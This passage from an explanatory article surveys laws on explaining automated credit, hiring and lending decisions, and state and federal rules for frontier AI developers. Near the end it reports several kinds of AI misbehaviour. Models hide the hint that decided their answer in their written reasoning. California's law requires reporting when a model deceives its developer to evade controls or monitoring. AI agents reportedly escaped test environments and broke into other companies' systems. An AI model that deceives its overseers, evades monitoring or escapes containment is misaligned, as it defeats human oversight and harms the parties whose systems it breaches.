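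The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that lenders could not use a model so complex that they were unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. In a second circular, in 2023, it added that a lender could not just pick the nearest reason from a sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what they bought, "purchasing history" would be too vague. The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Regulation B still applies, so a lender with an opaque model has the same duty as before, but less reason to expect the agency to enforce it strictly.

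Some states have tried to extend the duty beyond credit. Under a law Colorado passed in 2024, a company that used AI to refuse someone a job, a home or a loan would have had to state the principal reasons, including how the system contributed. The person could also have corrected wrong data and appealed. The legislature postponed that law, and a newer one, SB 26-189, is due to take effect in January 2027.

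Britain has loosened its restrictions on automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows companies to make most significant decisions without human involvement if they give people information about the decision and let them respond, request human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, remain more restricted.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers "high-impact" systems in areas such as hiring and lending. As far as is technically feasible, companies must prepare to explain a system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the data used to train it. A company with an opaque model might argue that explaining it isn't feasible, an excuse that the EU's Court of Justice has rejected. The Korean government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

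### What developers of the most advanced models owe

The American laws on *frontier* developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, are meant to prevent disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack. They give no new rights to a borrower or patient who has been refused.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a *safety framework*, a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks but requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises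 the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers.

In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made similar promises in an accord with the White House. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, so breaking them would not be illegal.

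None of these measures requires a model to explain its outputs or to state its reasoning faithfully. A safety framework helps justify the system, incident reports are a form of disclosure, and an audit can support either justification or disclosure. If a chatbot left out the hint that had decided its answer, as models often did in the experiments on written reasoning, its developer would normally not have to report it.

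California's law comes closest to an exception. It requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. False reasoning that hid dangerous behaviour could qualify. The developer would then have to report the deception, but would not have to make the model's reasoning truthful.

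These laws sensibly concentrate on the system, because tests and audits might show whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and an explanation of one answer wouldn't. Leaving out such explanations matters more when a developer relies on reading a model's reasoning to control the model. The framework would then have to explain why that reasoning can be trusted, and an auditor could ask for evidence.

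### Who has to explain, and who checks

The duties depend on the company's relationship with the people affected. An organisation that makes a decision about someone must usually explain it to them, while a developer must mostly provide evidence about its system to regulators, customers or the public. *SCHUFA* is an exception, because a company that never dealt with the loan application still had duties to the applicant.

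The law doesn't require the explanation to come from the system. A bank can use a readable formula, SHAP or a counterfactual, or have an employee work out what happened, as long as the explanation is accurate and clear enough. Europe's highest court and Regulation B both require it to be faithful to how the decision was made, but neither specifies how to test this.

Enforcement is therefore strongest where a breach is easy to see. An authority can establish that no person reviewed a suspension or that a company never sent a notice, but it is much harder to find out whether the reasons in a letter are the real ones. American borrowers can sue over a defective notice, as Fischl did, and win their actual losses plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages. However, someone who receives a specific but false reason is unlikely to know they have a case.

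The penalties for frontier developers are small compared with the GDPR's. The RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of any covered company's revenue. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was planning in early December to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. Those cases would be about containing AI systems rather than explaining them.

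People who suspected something was wrong brought the cases against Uber, SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet. A regulator that can inspect a model doesn't have to wait for a complaint. It could take a sample of refusal letters, change the factors listed in them and check whether the model's decisions change. The AI Office can order such access, but not to an ordinary bank's scoring model, so checks on most refusal letters will depend on national authorities.
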